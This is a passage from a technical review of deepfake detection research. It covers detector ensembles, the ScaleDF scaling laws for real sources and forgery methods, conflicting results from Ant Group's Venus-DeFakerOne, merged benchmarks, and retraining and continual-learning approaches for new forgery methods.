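FS-VFM reacts less strongly to blending seams than the other leading detectors, while BlenD was trained only on them. To test whether the two make different mistakes, Yermakov and colleagues averaged their predicted probabilities of a fake, without further training. The table gives the video-level AUC for some of the combinations they tested.

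| Detectors | 15 datasets | DFDC | Celeb-DF++ | DeepSpeak v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-VFM | 0.900 | 0.855 | 0.851 | 0.804 |
| BlenD | 0.913 | 0.810 | 0.794 | 0.756 |
| GenD-PE | 0.904 | 0.811 | 0.899 | 0.800 |
| FS-VFM and BlenD | 0.940 | 0.876 | 0.879 | 0.812 |
| GenD-PE and BlenD | 0.931 | 0.835 | 0.900 | 0.809 |
| All three | 0.940 | 0.864 | 0.909 | 0.829 |

FS-VFM and BlenD together reach 0.940, 2.7 points above BlenD alone. Yermakov and colleagues attribute the gain to different cues, with BlenD detecting seams and FS-VFM responding to something else about the face. Their table suggests that this is only part of the explanation, because pairing BlenD with GenD-PE, which has the same backbone and is just as sensitive to seams, still adds 1.8 points. Detectors trained on different data make some different errors even if they rely on the same cues, and averaging cancels some of those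 errors. The extra 0.9 points from using FS-VFM, which is slightly weaker than GenD-PE on its own, are better evidence that it uses other cues.

The evidence is stronger on DFDC. Adding GenD-PE to BlenD raises its score by 2.5 points, while adding FS-VFM raises it by 6.6, to 0.876. Forensics Adapter, the best single detector on DFDC in that comparison, scored 0.856. If the added noise and lost resolution hide the seams in many DFDC clips, a detector that depends less on seams would improve BlenD more. FS-VFM also scores 4.4 points higher than GenD-PE on DFDC on its own, which explains some of its advantage.

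## Adding more real sources and more forgery methods

Artificial blends and pretrained encoders both work around the limited variety of FF++. The alternative is to train on many more kinds of real and fake footage. Until late 2025, no dataset was varied enough to show how much that would help.

### What ScaleDF contains

*Scaling Laws for Deepfake Detection* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduced ScaleDF, a collection of 5.8 million real images from 51 existing datasets, each counted as one source, and 8.8 million fakes from 102 methods. The team tried to include every public dataset of real faces, whatever its original purpose, such as face recognition or age estimation. They took only part of the largest datasets so that none would dominate, for example 200,000 of the 3.3 million photographs in VGGFace2.

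Of the 102 methods, 21 swap faces, 20 reenact them, 24 synthesise whole faces, 18 edit features such as age, and 19 make talking faces. The newest include OpenAI's GPT-Image-1. Making the fakes took about 20,000 GPU hours.

Training uses 46 of the sources and 88 of the methods. The other five sources and 14 methods make up ScaleDF's own test set, so both its footage and its forgery methods are new to the detector. The team also tested on six older collections kept out of training: DFD, Celeb-DF v2, WildDeepfake, ForgeryNet, DeepFakeFace and DF40. DFDC is not among them. DF40 is a weaker test than the others because ScaleDF's methods include all six DF40 face-swap methods on which Chen and colleagues compared detectors.

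The detector is a deliberately simple model, a ViT-B pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to classify single face crops as real or fake. FSFM uses the same mid-sized transformer. When trained on all the data, the detector averages an AUC of 0.886 across the seven test sets.

### Two power laws

To measure the effect of variety, Wang and colleagues retrained this detector on random subsets of the data. In one series they drew between 5 and 32 of the 46 real sources and kept all the fakes. In the other they drew between 11 and 64 of the 88 methods and kept all the real images. They repeated each draw ten times and averaged the AUC over the seven test sets. Two formulas fit the results closely:

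1 − AUC = 0.729 × N^(−0.476), where N is the number of real sources

1 − AUC = 0.618 × N^(−0.375), where N is the number of methods

Under these power laws, each doubling of the sources cuts the error by 28% (2^(−0.476) = 0.72), and each doubling of the methods cuts it by 23% (2^(−0.375) = 0.77). Halving the error takes about 4.3 times as many sources or 6.3 times as many methods.

The paper lists the result of every run, which makes it possible to compare the formula for sources with the individual subsets.

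| Real sources | Average AUC | Worst and best subset | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.593, 0.765 | 0.661 |
| 8 | 0.708 | 0.603, 0.771 | 0.729 |
| 11 | 0.765 | 0.708, 0.820 | 0.767 |
| 16 | 0.798 | 0.676, 0.856 | 0.805 |
| 23 | 0.840 | 0.814, 0.864 | 0.836 |
| 32 | 0.857 | 0.808, 0.874 | 0.860 |
| 46 | 0.886 | – | 0.882 |

The averages follow the formula well, but the choice of sources also matters a lot. The best set of 16 sources did as well as an average set of 32, and the worst set of 16 did no better than an average set of 5.

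Using fewer sources also means using fewer images, so the team checked whether the number of images explained the results. The variety of the training data matters much more than the number of images. Keeping all the fakes but only a tenth of the real images, still from all 46 sources, lowered the average AUC from 0.886 to 0.879. Keeping all the real images but only a tenth of the fakes lowered it to 0.876.

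These checks don't address another possible weakness in the formula for sources. When the team removed a source's real images, they left in the fakes made from that source, and 78 of the 102 methods start from a real picture. A network trained on five sources therefore saw fakes made from dozens of others, and could lower its loss by treating the look of those other sources as a sign of forgery. Yermakov and colleagues found that detectors do worse on new data when the training set lacks the originals of its fakes, so part of the benefit of each added source may come from restoring those originals. Removing each source's fakes along with its real images would have separated this effect from the rest of the benefit.

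### What an AUC of 0.95 would take

Wang and colleagues estimate that an average AUC of 0.95 would need about 300 real sources or 700 methods. Setting the error to 0.05 in the printed formulas gives somewhat different numbers:

(0.729 / 0.05)^(1/0.476) ≈ 280 sources

(0.618 / 0.05)^(1/0.375) ≈ 815 methods

The first estimate is only rounded up. The second is more than a hundred methods too low, although the formula gives an AUC of 0.947 at 700 methods, which rounds to 0.95. Such forecasts are sensitive to small changes in the exponent. Raising it from 0.375 to 0.384 would lower the required number of methods from 815 to 700.

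Both figures lie far outside the measured range, at six times the number of sources and nine times the number of methods in the training set. The formulas don't include a minimum error, and data from up to 46 sources can't rule one out. According to the paper, the constants depend on its network, data and training settings.

The team tried to collect every public dataset of real faces and found 51, so reaching 280 would require new filming or new scraping. The team acknowledges that some of the 51 overlap. About three-quarters of the faces appear to be between 20 and 39 years old. New sources would help less if they resembled the existing ones.

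### More images of the same kind

A third series kept all 46 sources and 88 methods but used between a thousandth and a quarter of the images. The fitted formula is

1 − AUC = 0.112 + 21,000 × (N + 134,000)^(−0.915)

where N is now the number of images. The second term shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the constant 0.112 remains, so by this formula the average AUC can never exceed 0.888 without new sources or methods. Wang and colleagues put the start of the plateau at about ten million images.

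The evidence for a plateau is limited, because the full set of 14 million images is the only point above 3.7 million. AUC rose by 0.020 between 1.4 and 3.7 million images and by 0.021 between 3.7 and 14 million. The gains are slowing, since the second step added more data for about the same improvement, but the measurements don't show them stopping.

Larger networks raised the average AUC from 0.856 with 22 million weights to 0.900 with 303 million, but a network with 631 million weights did no better, at 0.899.

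### What variety replaces and what it doesn't

With this much training data, the choice of pretraining hardly mattered. The detector averaged 0.886 starting from ImageNet weights, 0.893 from CLIP and 0.886 from SigLIP 2, another encoder trained on captioned images. But when FF++ was the only training set, changing the same network's starting weights from ImageNet to FSFM raised its score by seven points. Some pretraining was still necessary, because a network with random starting weights learned very slowly.

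Augmentation remained important. The average AUC was 0.818 without it, 0.878 with random compression, and 0.886 with other kinds of image damage added as well. By the formula for sources, the same improvement would take about 2.7 times as many real sources. Augmentation slightly lowered the score on ScaleDF's own test set, so it helps mainly when the test images were processed differently from the training images.

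The clearest evidence that the number of sources and methods doesn't fully predict performance comes from removing FF++, which is one of the 46 sources and supplies four of the 88 methods. The two formulas together predict a loss of about 0.3 points of AUC, but the actual loss was 1.7 points. It fell mostly on older collections, with Celeb-DF v2 dropping from 0.915 to 0.868 and DFD from 0.793 to 0.758, while scores on DF40 and ScaleDF's own test set hardly changed. The other 84 methods, many of them much newer, did not make up for the loss of four methods from 2019 or earlier. Wang and colleagues conclude that a detector trained this way may also fail on future methods that differ greatly from those it has seen.

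A comparison with ForgeryNet, a 2021 dataset with only four real sources and 15 forgery methods, supports the same conclusion. The table gives the AUC of a detector trained on each dataset.

| Test set | Trained on ForgeryNet | Trained on ScaleDF |
|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF v2 | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| DFD | 0.813 | 0.793 |
| WildDeepfake | 0.821 | 0.815 |
| DeepFakeFace | 0.687 | 0.909 |
| DF40 | 0.833 | 0.980 |

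ScaleDF's variety improves detection of newer kinds of fakes, including the diffusion images in DeepFakeFace, but on the three older datasets ScaleDF does no better than ForgeryNet.

The ScaleDF detector also scores well below detectors that adapt CLIP and similar encoders using FF++ alone. On DFD, the five that Yermakov and colleagues compared average 0.964 per video, while the ScaleDF detector scores 0.793 per image. Averaging over frames usually adds only a few points, too little to explain the 17-point gap. BlenD, which was trained on only 25,000 of ScaleDF's real images and none of its fakes, matched the best of those FF++ detectors. How a detector learns from its data can therefore matter more than a twentyfold increase in the number of forgery methods.

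### When adding ScaleDF made a detector worse

A team at the Chinese company Ant Group found that adding ScaleDF to the training data of a larger system made it worse at detecting deepfakes. The system, *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), looks for deepfakes, edited photographs, altered documents and wholly AI-generated images, and builds on a vision-language model with about two billion weights. The team started with 2.336 million deepfake training images and added about 14 million from ScaleDF. The AUC on public deepfake benchmarks fell by 4.9% in relative terms, which would take a detector from 0.90 to about 0.86.

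The paper suggests three possible reasons. The new images may differ too much from the test images, they may largely repeat one another, or they may unbalance the training set. No experiment tests these reasons separately.

The result may conflict with the ScaleDF laws less than it seems to. Wang and colleagues tested on collections that they had kept out of training, whereas the public sources that the Ant Group team lists for its deepfake training data include FF++, Celeb-DF v2, DFD, DFDC and WildDeepfake, which also appear among its test sets. If the original 2.336 million images drew on those sources, the system had already trained on the footage and forgery programs in its tests. After the addition, about 86% of its deepfake training images came from ScaleDF, so the familiar material made up a much smaller share. A drop under those conditions is a reason to balance a training set, but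 it is weak evidence about performance on unseen fakes.

The Ant Group team later balanced its data, dividing the final training set of 12.5 million images fairly evenly among the four kinds of forgery and including some ScaleDF images. Adding more documents and AI-generated images at the last stage improved those two categories by about 6% each and left deepfake detection stable. The finished system averages 0.958 on deepfakes and scores 0.999 on Celeb-DF v2, but only 0.852 on DFDC, even though its training sources include DFDC.

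### Old fakes, new fakes and merged datasets

Training only on the latest fakes, as a developer with a limited budget might, can produce a detector that does poorly on older ones. Yermakov and colleagues trained separate models on FF++, FFIW (2021) and DeepSpeak v2 (2025), then tested them on benchmarks released between 2019 and 2025. The model trained on DeepSpeak v2 did poorly on older datasets, while the one trained on FF++ held up on both old and new ones. DeepSpeak v2 has six manipulation methods, FF++ four and FFIW three, so by the ScaleDF formula for methods, the model trained on DeepSpeak v2 should have done best. The researchers recommend training on old and new methods together.

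The cause is probably how the fakes were made rather than age. Half of DeepSpeak v2's programs render the whole frame, while all four FF++ methods blend an altered face into a real one, as most of the test sets do. The team's later experiment supports this. DeepSpeak v2's real videos made a good training set once self-blended images replaced its own fakes, so the problem lay in what the network learned from those fakes.

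Merging existing benchmarks is one way to cover both old and new forgery methods. *A Rich Knowledge Space for Scalable Deepfake Detection* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, ICLR 2026) combines several into MMI-DD, a dataset of 3.6 million face images with uniform preprocessing. Each image has a label for one of four types of deepfake and a description of the face and its surroundings, written by a vision-language model. The paper's detector adapts CLIP to match images with these texts, so it learns more than the distinction between real and fake. ScaleDF is four times the size of MMI-DD, although Jung and colleagues call MMI-DD the largest collection to date.

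Merging benchmarks for training leaves fewer to test on, because a benchmark used in training can no longer serve as a test on unseen data. The ScaleDF team left out every deepfake dataset except FF++ for this reason.

### Retraining as new methods appear

New forgery programs will appear after any training set is complete, however broad it is. GenD can learn a new method only through complete retraining, which Yermakov and colleagues list as a limitation. Retraining a detector of that size takes little computing. Even on all of ScaleDF, one training run took about 160 processor-hours, compared with 20,000 for making the fakes. It is harder to obtain labelled examples of each new method, with matching real footage, and to keep all the old data.

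Training an existing detector further on only the new examples can save effort, but the detector may lose its ability to recognise older fakes, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The loss can be severe, as it was on DeepfakeTIMIT after Pu and colleagues retrained CapsuleForensics on internet fakes. Fine-tuning on Deepfake-Eval-2024 improved detectors, but the study did not check for this loss on older datasets.

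*Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) sorts the remedies into three groups. The first limits how much training can change the weights that matter for old fakes. The second adds new parts to the network for each new task. The third, replay, mixes a saved sample of the old images into each round of training. Replay is popular because it is simple, and the ScaleDF results suggest that the sample can be small. Training on a tenth of the fakes, spread over all 88 methods, worked almost as well as training on the full set, although that network learned all the methods together rather than one after another.

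Some developers can't keep old images, but they can train a generator to produce substitutes. *When Generative Replay Meets Evolving Deepfakes* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with this approach, which is that the substitutes for real faces are themselves synthetic. If the generator resembles the new forgery program, the detector receives similar images with opposite labels, "real" for the substitutes and "fake" for the new forgeries. The paper's method scores how easily the two groups are confused and adjusts the training accordingly.

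A fair test of any of these methods has to cover old and new fakes together. *ARISE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests its detector after every update on all the attacks it has seen so far. Measuring forgetting alone would be misleading, because a detector that barely learns the new forgery method also forgets very little. *Preserving Knowledge across Space and Time for Continual Video Deepfake Detection* (2026) found this pattern in two earlier methods, STSP and IDER, which forgot less than competing methods when new kinds of fake arrived in sequence but had much lower overall accuracy.

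Miyachi and Uys provide the longest record of repeated retraining. Their company, BitMind, updates its detectors through an open competition. They tested three dated versions of each model on a fixed set of recent AI-generated media, including videos from Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, and scored them by AUC.

| Model | November 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.842 | 0.891 | 0.902 |
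| Video | 0.864 | 0.904 | 0.936 |

Only the November models had never trained on output from the generators in the test. The later models had trained on other output from the same generator families, so the table shows how quickly retraining closes a known gap. Their design may also have changed, so the gain can't be credited to fresh data alone. The test contains no older fakes, so it can't show whether the later models got worse at detecting them.

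The April models were then tested on fakes made more than two months after the models' release. They detected 92.3% of about 16,000 images and 80.0% of about 17,000 videos at a threshold of 0.5, and the rates stayed fairly steady over the three weeks of the test. A few months' delay between updates seems tolerable for this kind of material. The test included no real images or videos, so it did not measure the false alarm rate.

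The image model was kept current but still did not cover older face swaps well, scoring 0.811 on FF++ and 0.674 on single frames from DFDC. One of its four networks scored 0.211 on FF++ face swaps, far worse than guessing, but two others scored 0.95, so averaging obscured the first network's failure.

BitMind's separate model for videos of people did much better. Its AUC was 0.867 on Celeb-DF++ and 0.947 on DFDC, where the best single detectors trained on FF++ reached 0.87. Miyachi and Uys removed any near-duplicates they found between its training data and these benchmarks. The DFDC result is the best sign so far that broad, frequently renewed training data can help on that dataset, but the model also has about 1.45 billion weights and a video encoder, which could also explain the result. The score covers 1,011 clips instead of the usual 5,000, and if those clips came from DFDC's undamaged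 training part, they were easier than the ones other detectors faced.
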